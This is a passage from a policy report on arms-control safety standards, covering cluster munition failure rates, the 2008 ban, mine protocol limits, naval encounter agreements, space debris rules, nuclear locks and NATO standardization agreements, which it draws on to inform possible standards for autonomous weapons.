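The combat sample is small, at fewer than 400 bomblets. It is also skewed, because clearance teams recorded these sites only after somebody found duds there, so the true average for Lebanon could be lower than 10%. This skew cannot explain the whole gap, though. At the Norwegian test rate, the three shells at site 805 would have left one or two duds, but they left 17. The researchers also excluded shells that had opened too low or not at all. With those included, a quarter of the bomblets at site 601 Alpha failed.

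Test conditions explain much of the difference. Gravel is hard enough to trigger the impact fuze, so in Norway the self-destruct mechanism came into play only 35 times among the 9,408 bomblets, and it failed in nine of those cases. Without it, the dud rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. On soft or overgrown ground, more impact fuzes fail and the self-destruct mechanism matters more, but it works only if the bomblet has armed properly, and it relies on the same detonator as the impact fuze. The Lebanese bomblets were also several years older than the Norwegian ones. Conditions in Lebanon were still favourable, with professional gunners under little pressure and mostly hard ground.

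Manufacturers and governments defended the M85. Israel Military Industries, which made it, told an Australian Senate inquiry in February 2007 that its "hazardous dud rate" was 0.06%. This figure leaves out bomblets whose arming sequence stopped halfway. Norwegian researchers put 93 such unarmed M85s in a cement mixer to imitate rough transport, and 18 exploded. The British defence ministry combined its 0.74% and 2.3% results into an overall rate of 1.9%. Its commanders had assumed 0.74% when they fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq in 2003. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert remembered finding two to four duds per shell there, or 4 to 8%. Switzerland claimed that it had improved its own version, but King and colleagues replied that such small changes would not affect most causes of failure.

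Some of these positions did not last. Norway had bought the bomblets partly because makers showed it test failure rates as low as 1%, according to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid. But Norway kept them out of use and argued against an exemption. Britain had pressed for an exemption but gave up its M85s in May 2008, in the last days of the treaty talks.

The argument returned in 2024, when Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the treaty and claimed that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms reduce the danger to civilians. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) responds that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It also objects that, whatever the technology, a percentage limit does not cap the number of duds civilians have to live with. If every submunition fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 had met the 1%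 limit, about 40,000 duds would still have remained.

The M85 bomblet had a failure rate of 0.06% or 12%, depending on whether testers counted all duds or only armed ones, and whether they fired at gravel or an olive grove. A standard for autonomous weapons that used a rate of mistaken targets would therefore need to define carefully what counts as a mistake and the places and weather in which to test.

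### The ban of 2008 and the protocol that failed

Norway began negotiations on cluster munitions outside the CCW in February 2007 because the consensus process there was producing nothing. On 30 May 2008 governments agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of the weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan did not take part.

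The convention does contain a technical standard, but it covers design rather than performance. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is built to detect and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. An inspector can check most of these features from the weapon or its drawings without firing it, so the negotiators avoided the question of how to prove a failure rate.

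The United States kept pursuing a weaker agreement in the CCW. The draft protocol would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980, exempted those with a manufacturer-stated failure rate of 1%, and allowed a 12-year transition. Supporters argued that it would bind the countries with the largest stocks, none of which had joined the ban. About fifty states, mostly supporters of the ban, objected that it would make weapons they had outlawed seem acceptable again, and under the consensus rule the conference of November 2011 ended without agreement. In Geneva in 2026, by contrast, that rule helped the governments that wanted fewer legal restrictions.

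It is hard to know whether the protocol would have prevented more deaths than it caused. The M85 would have passed on its manufacturer's own claim of a 1% failure rate, and perhaps far worse weapons would have too. But Russia and the United States have since had no international limit on cluster munitions apart from the general laws of war.

### The reversal of 2017 and the war in Ukraine

On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the American rule's deadline, the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, cancelled the cut-off. He let commanders approve the use of old cluster munitions until the Pentagon had enough replacements, with no date set. A spokesman said safety technology had not progressed far enough, according to Reuters' *U.S. military to indefinitely delay ban on cluster bombs*. The memo also gave a strategic reason, quoted in Aftergood (2017), *Reversing Course, DoD Will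 Retain Cluster Munitions*: "We must not lose our qualitative and quantitative competitive advantage". Shanahan later referred to a possible war with North Korea.

This is how a restraint rule fails in the model of the two states. The United States had promised to give up most of a large arsenal, while Russia and China had made no similar promise and both said they could not afford to replace their stocks. The promise was easy to make while the deadline was ten years away and the wars were against insurgents. Shanahan also loosened the conditions for new purchases. A submunition can now qualify without meeting the 1% limit if it has certain electronic safety features, including one that makes an armed dud inoperable within 15 minutes.

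The United States bypassed its export limit during the war in Ukraine. On 7 July 2023 President Biden approved the transfer of artillery shells with older bomblets, although Congress had prohibited exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1%. He relied on a provision that lets a president give aid he considers vital to American security. He had to use it at least seven times to continue the transfers, according to *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* by Basmaci and Chappell, who worked for the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict.

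The Pentagon said that fewer than 2.35% of the bomblets in the cluster shells it sent to Ukraine would fail to explode, but it classified the tests behind that number. Historical data for the same types show failure rates of 6 to 14%, and *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates at least 20%, based on Norwegian People's Aid's own clearance work. A shell with 72 bomblets would leave one or two duds at the Pentagon's rate and about 14 at 20%. The transfer is easier to defend because Ukraine asked for the shells and bears most of the risk from the duds, but outsiders still can't check the failure rate used to justify it.

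By 2026 the United States was buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with Tomer, an Israeli state company, for the XM1208 shell. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped producing them. In December 2025 the US Army looked for domestic factories able to make 30,000 shells a year. The XM1208 holds nine submunitions, one fewer than the number that would rule it out under the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention would still prohibit it because its submunitions scatter fragments instead of each seeking a single target.

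The ban has held much better among its members. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual survey, counts 42 parties that have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 179 million submunitions. These stocks include the arsenals of Britain, France and Germany. The summary reports no known allegation that any party has used cluster munitions since 2008.

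Some countries outside the ban still use cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users in the year to mid-2026, and counts at least 1,063 people killed or injured by the weapons worldwide in 2025. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. The convention has 112 parties, but Lithuania left in March 2025 because it feared Russia. A review conference paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) describes this as the first withdrawal from any humanitarian treaty that bans a whole class of weapon.

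The American rule and the ban on cluster munitions both weakened when a government expected a major war. One memo ended the American rule, which covered the largest known stock of these weapons, while the ban had lost one member 17 years after it opened for signature. The ban lost so few members partly because the states with the strongest military reasons to keep the weapons never joined.

### The Red Cross attempt to measure unlawful wounds

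The ICRC once proposed a numerical standard for all weapons. International law prohibits weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" but does not define the phrase. Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, and a group of medical experts tried to define it in *The SIrUS Project* (1997), using the ICRC's records of more than 26,000 people with war wounds.

The project proposed that a weapon causes unlawful suffering if its design has any of these effects:

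- a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement
- the death of more than 25% of its victims in the field, or more than 5% in hospital
- wounds of the largest grade in the Red Cross classification, which surgeons assign by measuring the wound
- injuries for which no proven treatment exists

The thresholds for deaths were slightly above what ordinary bullets and shells had caused in the ICRC's data. Most existing weapons would therefore have passed, but anti-personnel mines, which tear off feet, would have failed.

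Medical associations supported the idea, but governments did not. Governments argued that the legal test is whether suffering is excessive for the military purpose, and the criteria measured only the suffering. A weapon that kills 30% of those it hits might also end a battle soonest. Donna Verchio, a US Air Force lawyer, made this case in *Just Say No!* (2001), adding that some weapons states had long accepted as lawful could fail the criteria. The numbers also depended on medical care as well as the weapon, since fewer wounded people die when a hospital is close. After government experts rejected the criteria at a meeting in Switzerland in January 2001, the ICRC withdrew them and turned to helping states conduct their own legal reviews of new weapons.

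Better data would have answered the complaint about hospitals but not the main objection, that a medical threshold would settle a legal question states wanted to decide themselves. A standard for autonomous weapons might avoid that objection if it specified only how to measure the rate of mistaken targets and let governments set the acceptable rate. But each government could then accept whatever rate it liked.

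### The numerical limits in the mine protocol

States have agreed to numerical limits on weapons when the limits were part of a treaty. The CCW's 1980 mine protocol did not prohibit anti-personnel mines and suffered from "limited support and poor adherence", according to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*. In May 1996 the parties replaced it with a stricter version that has a technical annex. The main limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of these must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The annex also requires every anti-personnel mine to produce a metal detector signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron.

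The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted these limits, although none has joined the 1997 ban on all anti-personnel mines. The limits were easiest for the United States to meet, because its scatterable mines already destroyed themselves within hours or days. China and Pakistan used an option to postpone compliance for up to nine years. Krasner found a similar pattern in telecommunications, where powerful states got standards that suited the equipment they already had.

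The technology also made the limits more realistic than a 1% limit for bomblets. An M85 bomblet that fails to explode destroys itself only if a chain of small parts works, whereas a mine that depends on a battery has a reliable back-up because it stops working when the battery runs out. But the protocol provides no inspectors to test a party's mines, and the parties only report on their own compliance once a year.

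Because the numbers are part of a treaty, they have one protection that the cluster munition rule lacked. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rolled back American restrictions on anti-personnel mines. He could do that with a memo because the restrictions were national policy. The annex still binds the United States, which would have to give a year's notice to leave the protocol.

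## Have rival powers kept to shared safety rules before?

The United States, Russia and China accepted the numbers in the mine protocol as parties to a treaty. They have also shared safety rules with weaker legal backing or none, covering encounters between warships at sea, debris in orbit, nuclear weapons and, since 2024, AI. They have mostly kept these rules when breaking them would have put themselves in danger, and have often ignored them when breaking them could bring a military gain.

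### Encounters at sea

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and their pilots flew mock attacks on the other side's ships. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs negotiated in two sessions of nine days. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical talks that drew little political attention. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

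Under the agreement, a ship that shadows another must keep far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and they must use recognised international signals when they manoeuvre close together. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that eventually signed such agreements with the Soviet Union.

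The agreement binds both governments, although it never went to the US Senate for ratification as a treaty would. It has no inspectors. A navy that objects to an encounter complains to the other country's naval attaché in its own capital, and the two navies review the complaints at an annual meeting.

That procedure survived a serious dispute in 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the United States sent USS Harlan County to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, then accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach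 and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the city.

Three years later the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising his own service's diplomacy, but as a hawkish member of the Reagan administration he had little reason to flatter the Soviet navy.

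Comparable counts of incidents before and after 1972 are hard to find. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. According to Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, the historian David Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and over 300 reportable incidents from then until 2016. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. However, the later total includes encounters with China, and the agreement gave both navies a reason to report incidents they might once have ignored. The figures therefore probably understate the improvement with the Soviet Union, but they cannot show how large it was.

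The negotiators left out two subjects on which the navies' interests clashed. The first was submerged submarines, whose value depends on hiding. The agreement requires warnings to ships when submarines exercise nearby, but it does not regulate how submarines behave towards each other, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993. The second was minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimums, while the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct. Moscow gave way in 1972 on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question, which was still unresolved 45 years later, as Moss writes for the U.S. Naval Institute.

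Vague wording became more of a problem after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017, one flew within 200 yards of USS Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. When an agreement requires pilots to be cautious, the two sides can disagree about whether such a pass breaks it. Moss suggests that the United States should reconsider fixed distances, because radar, satellite positioning and cameras now make them easy to check.

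The U.S. and Russian navies still held their annual consultation in Moscow in May 2021, after missing a year because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). In March 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Russian fighter clipped the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing the Americans to bring the drone down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The 1972 agreement would not have settled the dispute because it defines aircraft as manned.

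The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) covers both China and the United States. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting of 21 navies held every two years, had discussed such a code since 2000. Only China rejected it at the 2012 meeting, because the word "code" suggested a legal duty (Le Mière, 2014). The symposium adopted it in Qingdao, China, on 22 April 2014. The text is explicitly not legally binding, and the U.S. Pacific Fleet describes it as a standardised protocol for safety at sea. According to Marine Link, a draft resembled a handbook, with green, yellow and red flares for different situations and a list of English phrases.

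The code applies to navies but not to coast guards, which China uses heavily to press its claims in the South China Sea. Presidents Obama and Xi promised in 2015 to develop norms for coast guards, but six years later none existed. Washington and Beijing had also signed a consultative agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014. In 2015 Marine Link noted that these arrangements were mostly non-binding and contained exceptions, and that the two sides sometimes interpreted them differently.

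American commanders have described most of their meetings with Chinese warships as professional, but the rules have not restrained China when it wants to show that it objects to an American presence. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of USS Decatur near a reef that China claims. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous ten. That count comes from one side and covers encounters in the air, where the code's flares and radio phrases are less useful. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) also notes that incidents continued despite the agreements. China suspended its consultations with the US Navy in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies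 kept meeting in 1980 despite a much more serious dispute.

### Debris in orbit

At orbital speed, a fragment one centimetre across can disable a satellite, and each collision makes more fragments. In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler argued that these collisions could become a chain reaction. The American, European, Japanese and Russian space agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) in 1993, and nine more agencies have joined, including those of China, India and Ukraine.

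The committee published its guidelines in 2002. They ask operators to release no unnecessary debris, to prevent explosions by draining leftover fuel and batteries, to avoid collisions, and to clear low orbits (below 2,000 kilometres) within 25 years of a mission's end. They also ask states not to destroy spacecraft deliberately, or at least to do it low enough that the pieces soon fall into the atmosphere. In 2007 the UN committee on outer space, which works by consensus, adopted a shorter version without the 25-year figure, and the General Assembly endorsed it. ISO 24113, a technical standard first published in 2010, turned the guidelines into requirements that a buyer can put into a contract.

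None of the three texts is legally binding on states, but national regulators can make their contents compulsory. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, ruled in 2022 that satellites it licenses must leave low orbit within five years of ending their missions. The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023.

ESA (2026) measures compliance by tracking where objects go. Its compliance figures are estimates because it is difficult to predict how long an object will stay in orbit.

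| Objects | What ESA measured | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites under 1,000 kg in low orbit, missions ended since 2020 | In an orbit that decays within 25 years without any action | 86–99%, depending on size |
| Larger satellites in low orbit, missions ended since 2020 | Set to leave within 25 years | 57% |
| Satellites in low orbit that must act to comply, last decade | Succeeded | 5–85%, depending on the year, and rising |
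| Rocket stages in low orbit that must act to comply | Succeeded | 45–90%, depending on the year |
| Satellites in geostationary orbit, last decade | Moved out of the protected zone | 70–90% |

The high compliance rates for small satellites are weak evidence that operators deliberately follow the rules. Most satellites between 100 and 1,000 kilograms belong to large constellations, whose operators fly low for commercial reasons, and drag then removes the satellites at no cost to them. Heavy satellites in higher orbits are a better test because their operators have to reserve fuel or design for disposal, and only 57% of these satellites comply. Geostationary satellites comply more often, although nobody inspects them either. They share a narrow ring about 36,000 kilometres up, where a dead satellite threatens its owner's replacement as well as other operators' satellites.

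Engineers also acted before the guidelines existed when their own rockets were the hazard. After several upper stages of the American Delta rocket exploded, its operators began burning off leftover propellant in 1981. Europe's Ariane followed in 1990. The practice is still not universal, and ESA lists the upper stage of China's Long March 6A among the types that have broken up repeatedly. ESA concludes that compliance is too low to keep orbits usable in the long run. If present trends continue, the risk will grow to four times ESA's first target for sustainability.

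The rule against deliberate destruction had much less effect on military tests. On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile at its own old weather satellite, Fengyun-1C, about 850 kilometres up, and created more than 3,000 trackable fragments. China's space agency belonged to the IADC, and later that year China joined the consensus on the UN guidelines. Fragments of Fengyun-1C still appear in ESA's chart of near misses in 2025. On 15 November 2021 Russia, a founder of the IADC, destroyed its satellite Cosmos 1408 at about 480 kilometres and left about 1,500 trackable pieces. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, sheltered in their spacecraft. The number of fragments falling back to Earth peaked in 2022 (ESA, 2025).

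Military users did adjust their behaviour where it was easy to do so. The United States in 2008 and India in 2019 destroyed satellites below 300 kilometres, so most of the debris fell out of orbit within weeks or months, much as the guidelines advise. Deliberate break-ups account for 8.8% of the 661 recorded since 1957 but only 2.2% of those in the last ten years. Part of that decline is unrelated to diplomacy, since the Soviet Union used to routinely blow up some reconnaissance satellites at the end of their missions.

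In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all states to do the same, with Russia and China opposed. The United States had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, so it gave up less than a state still developing the weapon would have.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

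A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe, where a rogue officer or a host country's troops might otherwise have used one. No international agreement requires the locks, so each nuclear power decides for itself whether to use them, and outsiders cannot see whether a weapon has one.

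An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would also have been a catastrophe for the United States, which gave Washington a reason to help its enemy prevent one. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares how American governments decided whether to do so.

- **Soviet Union, 1960s.** The United States shared the idea. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that Moscow would learn of them.
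- **Russia, 1990s.** Help went much further. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on the safety and security of warheads, under an agreement of 1994.
- **China, 1990s.** Laboratories in both countries began exchanges, and Chinese scientists were interested in the locks, but Washington held the technology back. The exchanges collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.
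- **Pakistan, after 2001.** The Bush administration spent almost $100 million on helping to secure the arsenal, with training, fencing and detection equipment. It did not supply the locks.

Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. A government can explain the concept of a coded lock in a speech, and a rival's engineers can work out the rest. An advanced lock is part of the warhead, so anyone who helps a rival install one must pass on practical know-how that no manual contains, and may learn or reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Governments allow that kind of help only if their scientists have built trust through earlier work together. American and Russian laboratories had that trust by the mid-1990s, but the exchanges with China were still new and ended in scandal.

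The explanation is plausible, but four decisions by one country cannot rule out other explanations. American relations with Moscow were unusually good in the 1990s, so friendlier politics may have produced both the scientists' trust and the transfers. Pakistan was also a special case because the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits nuclear powers from helping states it does not recognise as nuclear-armed to make nuclear weapons, and officials disagreed about whether providing locks counted as such help. Pakistani officers feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

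The Soviet Union also fitted locks to its weapons. The American disclosures may have contributed, but how much is uncertain, since Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep control of those weapons.

Military AI would complicate the choice because a good test method for a drone makes it more reliable and therefore more useful in battle, whereas a lock makes a rival's warhead safer without making it more destructive. CNAS raises this as the main drawback of international standards for testing military AI, since a state would have to decide whether an enemy's unsafe weapons or its reliable ones are the greater danger.

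### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government published this in its own account of the meeting. They signed nothing, and the statement has no legal force.

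The agreement required little of either side. The United States, Britain and France had publicly made the same commitment in 2022, and no Chinese leader is likely to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. CNAS had predicted in 2021 that a promise of this kind would be easy to accept even without verification. A state would sign only if it already intended to keep humans in charge, so it would lose little if the other side cheated. The exception is a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for that situation, and Russia was not part of the Lima statement.

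The wording also doesn't settle harder cases, such as a president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. The decision would still be human, though perhaps not well informed. Neither country can observe the other's warning software, and the statement includes no way to check it.

Talks between the United States and China on AI have produced little. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin official discussions, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 without issuing a joint statement. When Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the published results were about tariffs, fentanyl and rare earths. In February 2026 both countries declined to sign the voluntary declaration on military AI in Spain. Neither government is known to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 that defines human control or allows the other to check it.

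### Which rules held

Whether rival powers kept to a shared safety rule depended mostly on whether it was an own-safety, coordination or restraint rule. The table lists each rule separately because some agreements contain more than one kind.

| Rule | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Common signals and phrases at sea | Coordination | In regular use, including between China and the United States |
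| No mock attacks or dangerously close passes | Restraint | Fewer breaches in the 1970s and 1980s, then frequent ones by Russia after 2014 and by China |
| Draining spent rocket stages | Mostly own-safety | Some operators did it before any guideline, though some designs still explode |
| Clearing the geostationary ring | Mostly own-safety | 70–90% success |
| Removing large satellites from low orbit | Restraint, with fuel as the sacrifice | 57% compliance |
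| No destructive anti-satellite tests | Restraint | Broken by China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 |
| Locks on a state's own nuclear weapons | Own-safety | Adopted by the United States and the Soviet Union without any agreement |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Own-safety for most states | No known breach, but no way to see one |

The ban on mock attacks held better during the Cold War than game theory would predict if the navies had met only once. Repeated contact and visibility explain this fairly well. The navies met every day at sea and every year for talks, and the target of a mock attack could see it happen. CNAS makes a similar point about drones. Rivals cannot inspect a drone's software but can see how it behaves, which is one reason CNAS proposes rules for encounters between autonomous systems. But Russia's behaviour got worse after 2014 even though violations were still likely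 to be detected, probably because the Kremlin by then wanted its close passes to be seen.

Anti-satellite tests show a weakness in sorting rules this way. Debris endangers the satellites of the state that creates it, so before China's 2007 test a planner might reasonably have classed the rule against creating debris as an own-safety rule and expected China to keep it. Outsiders often learn that a state values a military gain above its own safety only when it breaks the rule. The categories are therefore more reliable for clear cases, such as fuzes and locks, than for rules that bring both a safety benefit and a military disadvantage, as testing standards for autonomous weapons would.

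New technology can also make a rule more dangerous to follow. For centuries the law of naval warfare required warships to stop merchant vessels and see to the safety of their crews before sinking them. A surface warship could usually do that at little risk. A submarine had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it, and in the First World War Germany abandoned the rule.

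## How far do NATO standards bind the allies?

Allies should find common rules easier to keep than rivals do, and NATO has had a body for writing them since 1951. AFP's *NATO in push for common military equipment standards* (2024) reports a total of around 2,000 standards, on subjects from ammunition to driving a tank without accidents. The main instrument is the NATO standardization agreement (STANAG), in which member states agree to implement a standard. No court enforces a STANAG, and each state decides how much of it to implement and when.

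### How a STANAG takes effect

NATO (2022) sets out the procedure in a directive on standardization documents. A STANAG normally goes through five steps:

1. A NATO summit or the alliance's defence planners order a standard, or anyone with an interest proposes one. Allies cannot reject an order from the top, but they can turn down a proposal if they see no need for it or have nobody to write it.
2. A working group of national experts drafts the text. It must first look for a civilian or national standard that NATO could adopt, and it writes a new one only if nothing suitable exists.
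3. Each ally studies the draft and sends NATO one of six formal responses.
4. The NATO Standardization Office promulgates the standard, which means that it officially brings it into force. A committee decides beforehand how much support this takes. If the draft has that support and no ally has objected, the office gives allies ten more working days to do so, and silence counts as consent.
5. Each ally implements the standard by writing it into its own specifications, purchasing programmes or training, and reports its progress to NATO.

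NATO's standardization office cannot promulgate a standard over an objection, even under the fast-track procedure for urgent needs. But a reluctant ally has little reason to object, because it can stay out and let the others go ahead. In *Monitoring STANAG Implementation* (2018), Nikolaos Myriounis, who managed NATO standards for the Greek general staff, explains what each of the allies' six possible responses means.

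| Response | What the ally will do |
|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | Implement in full, by a stated date |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | Implement with exceptions, by a stated date |
| Ratifying, future implementation | Implement in full, with no date |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | Implement with exceptions, with no date |
| Not ratifying | Nothing, because it objects to the standard or cannot implement it |
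| Not participating | Nothing, because it lacks the equipment or the interest |

An ally can ratify a STANAG with reservations, which formally state the parts it will not implement or will implement only partly. It can use them to reject the part it would find most burdensome. It can also ratify the whole STANAG and never set a date for implementing it. When NATO staff chart compliance, they group allies that have promised future implementation without a date with those that have not replied.

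Under the directive, allies "shall" implement standards in line with their responses. But an ally may change its response at any time, and can withdraw from part of a STANAG by updating an electronic form. By comparison, the Pentagon needed a memo from the deputy defence secretary to cancel its 1% rule for cluster munitions. The committees that track implementation can only encourage allies to do more. Each ally judges its own compliance. The directive suggests that allies consider whether anyone has tested the equipment against the standard, but does not provide for outside inspectors.

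NATO also issues standardization recommendations (STANRECs), which cover only equipment. Allies use them voluntarily and do not promise to implement them.

### Why interoperability comes first

NATO's *Standardization* calls interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to work together, "the ultimate goal of standardization". The directive therefore puts standards that help allied forces work together into STANAGs, and equipment standards that are useful for other reasons into advisory recommendations.

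This rule makes it hard to use STANAGs to restrain military AI. Two allied armies can fight side by side even if neither limits how often its drones mistake a civilian car for a military one. A standard that set such a limit would not meet an interoperability need, so under the directive NATO would have to issue it as a recommendation.

Safety rules can still qualify if an ally's equipment endangers other allies. The STANAGs on fuzes and insensitive munitions are examples, because allies store, transport and fire each other's ammunition. A similar argument could apply to autonomous weapons. A commander whose troops share a base with an ally's automatic air defences needs to know how often those defences fire at friendly aircraft, and a common test would measure this. The argument is weaker for mistakes that harm only foreign civilians, although an ally that shares legal or political responsibility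 for a joint operation would have some reason to care about those too.

NATO has some influence over forces that take part in joint operations. Its evaluators use the standards to judge whether a unit can carry out its mission. According to NATO's page on standardization, last updated in 2022, units had to meet the standards to be certified for its Response Force. A state that wants its brigade in such a force therefore has a reason to comply, but only for that brigade.

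### What the allies implement

Slides that NATO staff prepared in 2020 list 11 joint publications, mostly on doctrine, and the number of allies that had reported implementing each one. The highest number was 14, for a 2008 publication on moving forces into and out of an operation. The lowest was five, for a 2016 publication on ocean surveys. The average was between nine and ten, or about a third of NATO's 30 members at the time.

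An ally may follow a publication's procedures without filing the report. But these standards should be the easiest to implement, because they need no new equipment. A NATO official told AFP in 2024 that procedures are easy to implement and that equipment is "where we have the larger issue". The 2020 slides also urged military representatives to order a review of how far their forces used NATO standards, which suggests that some allied governments did not know.

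Participation in writing the standards was uneven too. NATO has six boards for military standards, covering air, maritime, land, joint, logistic and medical matters. On each board, between four and eleven allies missed more than half the meetings in 2018.

### Artillery shells in Ukraine

The 155-millimetre shell is the standard heavy artillery ammunition of NATO armies, and NATO had a standard for it long before 2022. Allies had good reason to follow it, since an army that runs out of shells in a war will want to borrow from its allies. But in October 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, said that 14 allies had reserved the right to deviate from it, as Siebold reported for Reuters. Bauer concluded that there were 14 different types of 155-millimetre ammunition, which may overstate the problem, because a reservation can concern a small detail.

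Accounts differ on whether allied shells and guns have worked together in Ukraine. A Ukrainian diplomat said in 2023 that a Dutch shell did not fit a German gun, though AFP reports that the problem has since been resolved. But Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, relayed a Reuters report of July 2024 that crews could fire every kind of 155-millimetre shell from all the howitzers, as long as they specified which shell they were using. The gun's computer needs that information because shells differ in weight, shape and propellant. At a range of 30 kilometres, a 1% error in the assumed muzzle speed moves the point of impact by hundreds of metres.

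The shells mostly fitted, but armies lacked the data and permission to fire them. Janes reported from an artillery conference in May 2024 that Ukraine could use American shells because the United States sent its firing tables with them, while European armies could fire only shells they had produced themselves. The speakers, whom the conference rules kept anonymous, probably exaggerated.

National testing is a large part of the obstacle to interchangeable ammunition. European Security & Defence's *The NATO ammunition interchangeability challenge in the land domain* (2026) explains that after the Cold War, allies kept developing guns and ammunition through separate national processes while budgets and stocks shrank. An earlier article in the same magazine reports a survey in which most allies had ratified the ammunition standards, but national policies still stopped their troops from using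 each other's shells. An ally can therefore ratify a STANAG and still refuse to trust another ally's tests.

Commercial interest also works against standardisation. Bauer blamed the decline in standardisation on a shrinking defence market, in which a firm gains if its customers' guns accept only its own shells. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy had already tried to fix the problem among themselves. According to the Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo*, they signed a memorandum in 2009 to make their 155-millimetre guns and ammunition as interchangeable as possible.

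Ammunition is close to what game theory calls a pure coordination problem, except that the army gains from a common shell in wartime, while the manufacturer and the national testing authority gain from a separate one in peacetime. NATO enforces its standard for rifle ammunition, which shows that the alliance can make a common round work when it insists. But it left the artillery standard voluntary, and a NATO official admitted in 2024 that standardisation had been "good on paper but not so good in the field" (Reuters, cited in Euromaidan Press, 2024).

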